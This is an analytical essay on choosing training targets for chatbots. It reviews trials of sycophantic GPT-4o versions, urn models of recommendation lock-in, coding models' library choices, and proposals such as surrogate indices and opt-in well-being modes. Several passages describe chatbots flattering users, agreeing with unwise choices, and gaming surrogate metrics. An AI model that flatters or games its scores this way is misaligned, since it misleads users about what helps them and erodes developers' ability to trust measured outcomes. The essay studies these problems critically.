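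*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 adults in the United States. Participants in three groups were to have 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group, while a fourth group used no chatbot in the study. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do harm then.

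People who used the agreeing version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). If the scores are normally distributed, a random user of the agreeing version would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions had the same effect.

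Users' preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's advice was also 0.37 points smaller with the agreeing version. On average, users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for users of the agreeing version. Ibrahim and colleagues think that easy understanding from a chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them.

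The researchers detected no difference between users of the agreeing and neutral versions in time spent with others, feeling understood by them, or intellectual humility. Emotional well-being also didn't detectably differ between the three chatbots. Social satisfaction was a planned outcome but not a main one, so the finding about it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. That finding also doesn't show that the agreeing version is worse than no chatbot, because the comparison was with the neutral version, which may have done some good.

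In their last experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, unlabelled, for three turns each and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing style, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If a company let users pick a style, many would probably still pick a sycophantic one.

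### What the trials leave open about training

Liking and benefit came apart in both trials that measured well-being.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Effect on liking | Effect on lasting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Personal information and instructions for using it | No detectable difference in closeness or usefulness | No detectable difference in belief in one's ability to cope; well-being not measured |
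| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Strength of the steering vector | Warm versions more engaging, by a shrinking margin | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Instructions to agree, stay neutral or challenge | Agreeing version more helpful and understanding | No detectable difference in emotional well-being; less satisfaction with human company than with the neutral version |

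The harms were small on average, and none of the trials found that the more likeable chatbot made people's lives generally worse. The clearest result is that people liked it more without a matching benefit. Similarly, in the UK advice trial, most people said they had followed the advice, but their well-being hardly changed.

None of these trials randomised the training target. Two changed the text the model received, and Kirk and colleagues changed its activations. The trials show how warmth, agreement or personalisation affects users, but not how much of each a model would acquire if a developer trained it on satisfaction. To estimate that, a developer has to combine the results with studies of training, such as Meta's experiment with hearts, and assume that the trained behaviour resembles the behaviour in the trials.

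To test this directly, researchers could train two versions of the same starting model, one on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, then randomly assign users to a version and follow them for months. Liang and colleagues gave people models trained in these two ways, but each person used one for only about five minutes.

### Two equally good patterns

The trials treat each person separately, but one user's choice can affect what the model recommends to other users. A developer may reward the model for recommendations that people adopt. Later models also learn from the code and study tips that users publish, and a model that searches the web finds popular patterns more often.

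Suppose patterns A and B are equally good and have one adopter each. New users arrive one at a time and adopt whatever the model recommends. The model recommends each pattern with probability proportional to its number of adopters, so the first new user has an even chance of getting A. If she does, A has two adopters and B has one, and the next user gets A with probability 2/3.

Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After n draws, the probability of any particular sequence with k reds is

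k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The k reds can appear among the n draws in n! / (k! (n − k)!) different orders, all equally likely. Multiplying this number by the probability of one order gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After two draws, for example, zero, one and two reds each have a probability of one third.

The share of red therefore settles down in the long run and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, as *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* sets out. There is a 20% chance that one of the patterns ends up with more than 90% of users, and on average the more popular one gets 75%, although neither is better.

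Chance matters most at the start. If A has 70 of the first 100 adopters, its final share will probably lie between about 61% and 79%. Someone who saw the figures later might conclude that users prefer A, when the figures only reflect what happened to the first few dozen people. Economists call this lock-in. *Vertex-reinfoced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* reports that the economist W. Brian Arthur and others used urns of this kind to explain patterns of market share.

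If the model always recommends the pattern with the most adopters, and chooses at random only while the patterns are tied, every user after the first new adopter will be recommended the pattern that person adopted.

Between these rules, the outcome depends on how strongly the model favours popularity. Suppose it gives a pattern with x adopters a weight of x to the power α. With α at 2, a pattern with twice as many adopters as its only rival gets four times the weight, so the model recommends it 80% of the time. With α at ½, a pattern with four times as many adopters gets only twice the weight, so its lead shrinks. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general result that only one pattern keeps gaining adopters for ever if α is above 1, and that the shares become equal if α is between 0 and 1.

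Training can easily push α above 1. Suppose the starting model recommends patterns in proportion to their adoption, x, and users rate familiar patterns higher, so that the reward is ln x. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies each starting probability by e^((ln x)/β), which equals x^(1/β). The final weight is then x^(1 + 1/β), so α is 2 when β is 1, and it stays above 1 however gentle the training is.

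Real users don't always follow recommendations. If one in ten ignores the model and picks A or B at random, the shares eventually return to half each under the proportional rule. The return is extremely slow, because the expected gap between the shares halves only when the total number of adopters has grown about a thousandfold. If the model instead always recommends the leader, and one in ten users still picks at random, the leader ends up with 95% of adopters.

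### Whether the better pattern wins

Patterns usually differ in quality, but this helps the better ones spread only if people can recognise which they are. In the revision table, 70% of students adopt rereading when the model recommends it and 40% adopt self-testing, although self-testing helps far more. Under the proportional rule, rereading eventually takes over almost completely, because each recommendation of it produces more adopters. More data makes this rule more certain to promote the worse method. If the model always recommends the leader, self-testing wins if it gets the first new adopter, which has a probability of 40/110, or about 36%.

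People can judge a song much better than they can judge a revision method, since they only have to listen to it. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts) describes a music website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Only some of them could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Success still depended partly on quality, and the best songs rarely did badly.

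*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' true popularity and displayed the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole.

Both results fit a process between the pure urn and a fair contest. They may understate the influence of a recommending model, because visitors to the site could try several songs, while someone who asks for a code design often gets only one. But the model can explain why an unpopular option is better, which a download count can't do.

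The experiments also concern taste, where one listener's download doesn't prevent anyone else's. Convergence does more damage when people compete for the same thing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that decisions can be worse overall when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone.

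For example, two firms might each want to hire one person from a pool with a single outstanding candidate. If both use the same algorithm, which ranks her first 60% of the time and last otherwise, one of them hires her 60% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter instead, each recruiter ranks her first only 55% of the time and last otherwise, but their mistakes are independent. Both overlook her about 20% of the time, so one of the firms hires her about 80% of the time.

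The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in a model of hiring with advice. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models. For language models that give recommendations, the concern applies more to advice about jobs or flats than to advice about revision, since one student's self-testing doesn't make it harder for others to do the same.

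### Which libraries code models choose

Programming offers some of the best evidence of convergence, because choices leave a record in the code. One such choice is which libraries, or packages of ready-made code, to use. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight language models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, and the same three were the most common for every model. One of the three, the numerical library NumPy, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

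The team also asked the models to write initial code for five projects that needed high performance, for which Python is usually a poor choice. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for such work. Their recommendations when asked to rank the options poorly predicted what they then used. A developer who evaluates only a model's stated advice could therefore miss the preferences that shape users' programs.

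The prompts asked for an external library, which may have increased the use of NumPy, but other wordings gave similar results. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Coding agents, which change existing projects directly, use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five agents had proposed to public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, but only 1.3% of the proposals added a new library to a project. In the rest, the agents probably worked mostly with libraries that the projects already had. The variety may therefore largely reflect people's earlier choices, so it may not contradict the earlier study.

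Agents can also rely heavily on a few libraries even when they use many overall. Among the proposals that imported an external library, 36% of those in TypeScript or JavaScript used React, and 42% of those in Python used pytest. Both are sensible defaults in many projects, so these figures don't show that the agents chose badly.

New projects reveal more about a model's own preferences. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests that didn't name a tool, such as "add feature flags". Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the test with Claude Fable 5. The model made 761 identifiable choices, including GitHub Actions for automated building and testing in all 55 cases and Stripe for payments in all 21.

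Other leading choices changed between models. When asked to add a cache, which stores results so that a program needn't compute them again, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own, while Fable 5 did so in 16 of 28 cases instead of using a product such as Redis. Across all categories, the share of custom code rose from 11% to 21.4%. The leading choice changed in six categories between the original study and the repeat. A new model can therefore displace an established tool, which a simple urn doesn't represent because its rule never changes.

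Amplifying sells research to companies that make such tools, so it has an interest in showing that models' choices matter. The test repeated the same requests on only four small projects, so 21 out of 21 is weaker evidence than 21 independent choices would be. Each model faced the same requests, which makes the differences between models more convincing than the exact percentages.

Custom code doesn't necessarily bring variety. All 16 of Fable's caches kept results in the program's own memory, and Redis was the suggested later replacement for every one. The projects would share a design and any weakness in it, but they would have no shared library that somebody else maintains.

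### From today's code to tomorrow's recommendations

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes that popular technologies appear more often in training data, so models support them better and more people use them, which makes them even more common in the next training data.

AI already writes enough code for this to be possible. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of 2024 AI had generated 29 to 30% of the Python functions that contributors in the United States published on GitHub. Suppose that models write 30% of new code and always use library A, while people write the rest and choose A as often as it appeared in the previous generation of code. If A starts at 50%, then

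next share of A = 0.3 + 0.7 × current share

gives 65%, 76% and 83% over three generations, even though people have no preference for A. If people instead kept choosing each library half the time, A's share would stay at 65%. The loop therefore depends on whether people copy what they see as well as on how models choose.

Evidence about individual programmers suggests the opposite. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) examined more than 80 million contributions to Python projects and reports that using AI increases the number of new libraries and combinations of libraries that programmers use. Programmers as a group can still become more alike. If one programmer uses libraries A and B, another uses C and D, and an assistant leads both to use A, B and E instead, each goes from two libraries to three, but the group goes from four to three.

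There is good evidence that models favour certain libraries, but it is much less certain that their recommendations are narrowing the range of libraries people use overall. To test this, researchers would need to compare similar programmers who do and don't use AI, and count the libraries used by each group as a whole as well as by each person.

### What people gain from sharing a pattern

People who use the same pattern can help each other. A programmer who joins a project finds a familiar design, two programs that use the same data format can exchange files, and a student whose classmates also test themselves can swap questions with them. Twist and colleagues say that defaulting to well-known libraries can speed up early work and make programs more compatible. More people also have a reason to find and fix faults in widely used code.

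These benefits can justify uniformity even when the popular pattern is slightly worse. Suppose a user gets value q from a pattern's quality, plus b times the share of other people who use it. If A and B are equally good, everyone gets q + b/2 when users are split evenly between them, and q + b when everyone uses A. Users are therefore better off if the urn happens to favour one pattern.

Now suppose that everyone uses B, and that A is better by 2 units but using the same pattern as everyone else is worth 5. Someone who switches alone gains 2 and loses 5, so she is right to stay, even though everyone would gain 2 if they all switched. A model that judges each recommendation only by its effect on the user who receives it will keep recommending B. A model with millions of users might be able to coordinate a switch, but the first to follow its advice would be worse off until enough others switched,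 and they would need to know that.

When a pattern spreads, its faults spread with it. Suppose that 1,000 programs each need a library, and that any library has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw this year. On average, ten programs will be affected, whichever libraries they use. If they all use the same library, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. If they are spread evenly over 100 libraries with independent flaws, there is a 63% chance that at least one library develops a flaw, but it is very unlikely that more than 50 programs will be affected. A fix is easier to distribute when every program uses the same library, but 1,000 programs failing at once may do far more harm than 1,000 failures spread over many years.

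Convergence also removes the evidence that would reveal a better option. If a model recommends rereading to every student, its developer can't learn from the records that self-testing would have helped them more. The developer can keep collecting that evidence by choosing the method at random for a small share of students. With a million students, 1% would be 10,000, which is plenty to detect the six-point difference between the methods in the revision table. But randomly choosing a data format that colleagues have to share would leave some of them unable to open each other's files.

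## Proposed targets that go beyond satisfaction and adoption

A developer can learn which revision method helps by recommending methods at random to a few students, but only if someone has decided what counts as helping and when to check. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide this. Most still make some use of satisfaction or adoption, but don't try to maximise either.

### Scoring what happens later

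The most direct proposal is to wait and score how the recommendation turned out. After her exam, Maya could say how much she regrets following the plan, or a reviewer could judge how far she has come towards the aim she described in September. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking willing users such questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on the answers only after validating them.

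In the RLHS shop, early ratings rewarded confident false claims, and hindsight feedback corrected this. Late scores address the same problem, but they work less well when the user can't see what she missed. Suppose 30% of people who leave a job on a model's advice regret it, but only 10% of people who stay on its advice do. Those who stay never find out what leaving would have been like, so their low regret is weak evidence that staying was right. A model trained to minimise regret could learn to advise against any change.

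Measured progress towards a goal depends on who sets the goal. If Maya plans 20 hours of self-testing and does 16, she reaches 80% of her target. If the model first talks her down to 10 hours and she does them all, she reaches 100%, despite doing six hours less. Recording her goals before the model discusses them prevents the model from lowering the target this way, but like any standard based on initial preferences, it counts a sensible change of mind as a failure.

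As with life satisfaction, late outcomes are better for comparing whole models than for rewarding single answers. Suppose Maya has 40 conversations with the model over the year, each conversation raises her exam mark by 0.1 points, and marks vary between students with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one conversation, the developer would need about 350,000 students in each of two groups. To detect the 4-point effect of all 40 conversations, the developer would need about 220 students in each group.

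Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a training signal despite this. The easiest is to score each answer for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see a quarrel from the other side, or comforting her without declaring her right. Researchers would still have to check that such answers lead to better outcomes. The hardest is to compare whole histories and prefer those that end with less regret, which requires collecting labels over months. An easier alternative is to use a second model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and to reward the first model whenever the predicted outcome improves.

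Suppose this predictor expects Maya to rate the year's coaching 5 out of 10. The model asks when her exam is, and the prediction rises to 6.5. It then praises rereading, and the prediction falls to 6. The rewards for these answers are 1.5 and −0.5. In May she gives an actual rating of 7, so the last reward is 7 − 6 = 1. The total is

1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 7 − 5 = 2

which is her actual rating minus the first prediction. The model had no influence over the first prediction, so the extra rewards don't change which behaviour scores best over the year. They only deliver some of the feedback sooner. This technique is called potential-based shaping, and as Anderson and colleagues point out, it helps to assign credit but cannot tell the developer which outcome to want.

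The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer can't wait until May and leaves out the last reward. The total reward is then the final prediction minus the first one, so the model can increase it by doing whatever raises the final prediction, even if the actual outcome doesn't improve.

### Early signs that predict later results

Economists have the same difficulty when they evaluate job training, because its effect on people's careers takes years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes, called surrogates, into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

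For revision advice, the developer would start with last year's students, whose exam marks it knows, and fit a formula that predicts those marks from what the students had done after two weeks. It would then give two versions of the model to random halves of this year's students and compare the marks that the formula predicts. In the simplest case,

predicted effect on marks = γ₁ × effect on sessions completed + γ₂ × effect on quiz score

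where γ₁ and γ₂ come from last year's data. If each extra session went with 0.5 more exam points and each extra quiz point with 0.2, a version that adds two sessions and five quiz points should raise marks by 2.

The key assumption is surrogacy. Among students with the same early results and the same background, knowing which version a student used must not help to predict her exam mark:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

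Here W is the version, Y the mark, S the early results and X the background. Surrogacy fails if the new version raises quiz scores by hinting at the answers, because the formula still adds 0.2 exam points for every quiz point. The method also needs a fair comparison between the two groups, which random assignment provides. Finally, the early results must predict marks this year just as they did last year.

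These data can't show whether surrogacy holds, because last year's records don't include the new version and this year's don't yet include the marks. But if the other assumptions hold, and the new version can change marks by at most c points in ways the early results miss, a bound in the paper implies that the estimate is wrong by at most c points. A developer who thinks c could be 3 should not rely on a predicted gain of 2 points.

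Athey and colleagues tested the method on a trial of job training for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, with 5,445 participants. They fitted the formula to data from three other places, without using Riverside's long-term results. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, their estimate came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests. Somebody would have to run trials long enough to measure the long-term outcome before study advice could be added to it.

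The weights in the formula can be wrong even when the whole effect comes through the early results. Conscientious students do more sessions and also get better marks for other reasons, so last year's data may show 0.5 extra exam points per session when a session adds only 0.2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes estimates of long-term effects too high, and that an early measure can even rise while the late one falls. Suppose an update gets the 80% of users who are loyal to spend 10 more minutes a week with a chatbot, while the other 20% spend 5 minutes less and 4% of that group leave as a result. Average use per user rises by about 7 minutes in the first week, but the company loses 0.8% of its users.

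### What platforms have learned from short experiments

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about predicting long-term effects. Early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter tests is worth the loss in reliability.

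Some of the exceptions resemble the ways advice can fail. Facebook left a random group of users without some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into each task and gradually came back less often. A flattering study adviser could produce the same pattern and would pass a two-week test.

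A surrogate may also stop working once people act on it. Suppose users who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60. A team that sends everybody a notification on day 7 will raise that day's activity without affecting whatever kept people using the product. The workshop discussed a similar case, calling it metric gaming. This problem is the causal form of Goodhart's law. It is a bigger danger in training than in testing because training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the score.

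*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a field study, is more encouraging about optimising a surrogate index. It compared the 18-month revenue from different rules for targeting customers. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice, but the rule based on the surrogate index did better. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare that rule with one trained on actual 18-month revenue. They also found that participants distrusted elaborate indices that nobody could explain, and often struggled to improve on the early version of the outcome itself. They conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

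In most of these experiments, the late outcome is continued use or revenue, so even a perfect surrogate would only predict what is good for the company. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of recommender systems in general, arguing that companies moved from clicks to "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product. Jonathan Stray, one of Sigerson's co-authors, defends retention in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, on the grounds that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. That is reasonable for a search engine that people could easily replace, but less convincing for a chatbot that makes other people's company seem like hard work, as the agreeing version of GPT-4o appeared to do.

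### Weighted sums and exchange rates

Instead of choosing between satisfaction and benefit, a developer can add them:

reward = rating + λ × exam points gained

where λ is the number of rating points that one exam point is worth. This prevents training from pursuing one quantity while ignoring the other. Meta's reward for its chatbot was a sum of this kind, with weights for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

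In the revision table, self-testing is rated 0.8 points lower than rereading, but its expected benefit is 1.8 exam points higher. Self-testing is therefore the best choice if λ is above 0.44, meaning that a rating point is worth less than 2.25 exam points. The checklist is not the best choice at any positive λ, because rereading has a higher rating and a higher expected benefit.

The data can't determine λ, because it expresses how much displeasure a better mark is worth, and Maya and Tom would set it differently. A developer who gives both parts "equal weight" has also made that choice, perhaps without noticing. If ratings are out of 5, equal weights make one rating point worth one exam point, and self-testing scores higher. If the developer first converts ratings to percentages, each rating point becomes 20 percentage points, and rereading scores higher even though the weights are still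 equal.

No choice of λ prevents the model from flattering users, because praise that raises the rating without lowering the exam mark always increases the sum. The sum limits only how much benefit the model will give up for a higher rating.

### Satisfaction as a minimum or a warning

Another option is to maximise benefit while keeping satisfaction above some minimum. Once answers reach that minimum, flattering people further doesn't raise the model's score. The minimum also protects users from a model that gives effective advice so rudely or obscurely that they don't want to ask again.

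A minimum rating has different effects depending on whether it applies to the average or to every answer. Suppose the average rating must be at least 4. The best mixture is then to recommend self-testing to 75% of students and rereading to 25%, for an average benefit of 2.75 exam points. The students told to reread get worse advice only to raise the average rating. At this limit, the developer is again trading 2.25 exam points for each rating point, so the minimum sets an implicit exchange rate.

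If every answer must instead be rated at least 4, self-testing is ruled out, because its rating is 3.8. Suppose there is also a shorter self-testing routine, rated 4.1, that adds 2.4 exam points per student advised. The minimum would select this routine, since it helps more than rereading or the checklist. No weighted sum would select it, because λ would have to be above 0.5 for it to beat rereading and below 0.375 for it to beat full self-testing. A minimum can therefore select compromises that no weighted sum would, but a developer who sets it too high will exclude the most useful advice.

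Adoption can have a minimum too. A requirement that at least 30% of students take up a method would exclude a perfect plan that almost everyone ignores but allow self-testing, which 40% adopt. Above that level, the model would have no incentive to pressure anyone. Anderson and colleagues instead propose direct limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. These limits depend on detecting the failures, which is hardest when the user's account of a conflict is the only evidence.

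A more cautious option is to leave ratings out of both training and release decisions, but investigate when they change sharply. Ratings stay more informative when nobody is selecting models to raise them. This is hard to maintain inside a company, because a team whose managers praise it for higher ratings will find ways to raise them, even if the training reward leaves them out. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that platforms publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that design their recommenders, as well as the weights inside the systems.

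### Staying unsure and asking

In an assistance game, the system has to learn what to optimise for, whereas all the targets so far require the developer to decide in advance what to score. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a system share one reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The system starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down from what the person says and does.

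Suppose a student asks for help with revision, and the model doesn't know whether her aims are like Maya's or Tom's. The table shows the value of each recommendation to the student.

| Recommendation | Student with Maya's aims | Student with Tom's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | 8 | −4 |
| Checklist | 1 | 3 |

If both aims are equally likely, either recommendation is worth 2 on average. If the model first asks "Do you want to master the subject or just pass?", it can choose the right recommendation, which is worth 5.5 on average. Asking is still worth 5 after subtracting 0.5 for the student's time and annoyance. When the model is 95% sure that her aims are like Maya's, recommending self-testing immediately is worth 7.4 and asking first is worth 7.25, so it should not ask. With these numbers, it should ask whenever this probability is between about 7% and 93%.

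This addresses the problem of models treating guesses about the user as knowledge. It also penalises each question, which Composer's early reward did not, so the model asks only when the answer could change its advice enough to outweigh the penalty. A model that is unsure what the student wants also has a reason to show her a timetable before adding it to her calendar, because it could learn from her objection.

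The approach still needs someone to supply the numbers in the table. It also needs an accurate account of how people's words relate to what they want. If the developer assumes that students who ask for rereading know how well it works, the model will become more confident in a wrong conclusion each time a student asks for it. The standard version also assumes that what the person wants stays the same. But a question that mentions mastery first may create the aim it is meant to reveal, and a year of advice may change that aim.

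Training a language model to behave this way raises the earlier difficulties again. The developer has to reward the model either for the student's outcomes, which take months to observe, or for asking questions that raters consider good, which it can do by sounding curious.

### An opt-in mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues combine several of these ideas in one proposal. They argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being, and that users should choose whether to turn it on. The ordinary mode could stay as it is. They say that immediate preference is a reasonable target for summaries and code, but that people now also ask chatbots for advice on relationships and hard decisions, where the answer they want to hear often doesn't help them.

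Their main argument is an analogy with people we trust for such advice. A therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a good mentor sometimes says that an idea is bad. We trust them partly because they are willing to disagree with us, and a model trained to please the user in the next turn can't earn that kind of trust.

Users would also choose a role for the model. A concierge carries out the request, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If a student asked the coach for a rereading plan, it would tell her that self-testing works better and briefly explain why, given her stated aim, but she could still insist on rereading. The model would be scored on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress, and separately on truthfulness and support, with different weights for different roles. Models in this mode would also have to stay within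 limits on harm to other people.

In *Designing Trustworthy LLM-based Wellbeing Recommendation through Controllable Interaction*, Said and Weilenmann propose finer controls in a separate layer between the language model and the user. The layer would have explicit settings for how direct the advice is, how the model explains it and how easily the user can override it. For example, the same advice could appear as "You should go for a run today" or as a tentative suggestion. Researchers could then vary one setting at a time and measure how far people rely on the advice. However, the layer doesn't determine which advice is good. Anderson and colleagues also doubt that product design can do enough while the underlying model has learned to give answers that win approval.

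Making the coach opt-in largely answers the charge of paternalism, since nobody gets one without asking. Anderson and colleagues admit that the answer is incomplete, because defaults and labels still steer people. A bigger weakness is that the people who would benefit most may never turn the mode on. Someone sure that her sister is entirely to blame, for example, has little reason to pick a coach. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabelled styles, more than half chose the one that agreed with them.

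Voluntary use also makes the mode hard to evaluate. People who choose it may report less regret later simply because they are more reflective. To test whether the mode itself reduces regret, the provider would have to give it at first to only half of the users who ask for it.

### Long-term user value

*Long-Term User Value* (2025), a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre, proposes that feeds should serve users' long-term value. It defines this value by users' deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and leaves each platform to decide how to serve them. The best evidence of these preferences is what people state through settings and controls. Where that is missing, platforms can use surveys or the accounts people choose to follow, and failing those, predictions that extend the survey answers to other users. Engagement alone is never sufficient evidence.

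This addresses the mistake of reading every click as a preference. The institute also suggests checking from outside the platform whether many users regret the time they spent or report losing control. If they do, the platform is not giving them long-term value, even if its own figures suggest otherwise.

A chatbot could apply the definition more easily than a feed, because it can ask each person about her aims in ordinary language. But most people never change a feed's settings, and many would skip the chatbot's questions too. Stated preferences are also the most trusted evidence in the ranking, although a student's stated aim deserves much more trust than her choice to study by rereading.

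Moehring and colleagues, a working group that the institute convened, add a way to check the results. Platforms would continuously keep some users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months, publish the overall differences and let an independent auditor examine them. Such a group would show whether a year of chatbot updates had left people better or worse off, if the company measured something besides use, but not which update was responsible. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of long experiments, because the product being tested keeps changing.

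### The argument against "alignment myopia"

Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, use "alignment myopia" to mean a focus on immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. They argue that current training assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what benefits them over time, and that this assumption becomes less accurate as people use the same system every day.

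They review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of themselves, and find in each area that ratings capture the immediate benefits but miss harms that build up slowly. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early gains in productivity, but the doctors' expertise gradually eroded. A doctor rating each answer would probably have been satisfied throughout. Some harms appear only in groups, for example when people who get their answers from a chatbot stop contributing to the sources that everyone relies on.

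The review is better at showing what ratings could miss than how much harm occurs. It combines experiments with theory and researchers' warnings about the future. The trials of warm and agreeing chatbots were too short to detect a loss of skill over a year, so they don't refute the argument. But their small average effects are a reason not to assume that the harms are large for everybody.

Denton and colleagues want developers to balance immediate usefulness against later effects, and to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and by which values, but they don't offer a finished target. They explain that this rarely happens because studies that follow people for months are hard to scale up, users' lives change for many reasons besides the chatbot, and the findings usually arrive after the developer has finished the model. Written principles don't solve the problem by themselves,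 because training usually applies them to one answer at a time.

### What measuring the long term would cost

Time may be a greater obstacle than money. A company that replaces its model every four months will get the results of a year-long trial eight months after retiring the model. The results are still useful if early signs predict later outcomes in the same way for the new model, but that is the assumption most likely to fail when the new model has learned new ways to please people.

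To measure progress, a company also has to know what people were trying to achieve and what happened to them afterwards. For advice about a marriage, that record is more sensitive than a thumbs-up, and it includes information about a spouse who never agreed to share it. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies should collect as little as possible, and only from volunteers, and that training on engagement already affects people's lives without anyone checking how. This is a fair reply to those who prefer the present system, but it doesn't make the data safe.

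Delayed outcomes pose less privacy risk when the company uses them to test a model than when it uses them to train one, because testing requires far less private information. To compare two versions of a model, the company needs only each volunteer's score and which version she used. To reward particular answers, it has to connect the score to her conversations and keep both for months.

A company could avoid the follow-up by asking users about their well-being straight away. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, a post by amandango, proposes a public ranking of AI products based on how people say each interaction affected them, including whether it made them feel more able to make their own choices. These are short-term reports, as amandango accepts. They are easy to collect and cover more than a thumbs-up does, but a flattered user may well report feeling more capable.

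Every long-term target also revives the dispute over paternalism, because somebody has to decide what "better off" means before scoring it. The dispute is mildest when the model is scored on the user's progress towards an aim she described herself, and most serious when the company chooses a well-being questionnaire and trains everyone's model to raise users' scores on it.

### What developers say they aim for

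OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want more than satisfied users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, and the Spec has included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025. In an August 2025 statement about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared more about whether users had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that its goal was not to hold their attention. But it also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

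Doing what one came to do is close to making progress towards a stated goal. Returning is measured as retention, which would fall when a user no longer needs help, as with the woman who learned to write her German emails herself.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that the model should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about people's well-being is. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, and judges this reliance partly by whether they would endorse it on reflection. This target is close to value alignment and has the same practical difficulty, since the company has to infer what each user would endorse.

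Statements like these show what a company intends, or what it wants people to think it intends. OpenAI had had a rule against sycophancy for about two months when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well models follow each principle. Such tests can show whether a model behaves as the company intends, but not whether people are better off months later.

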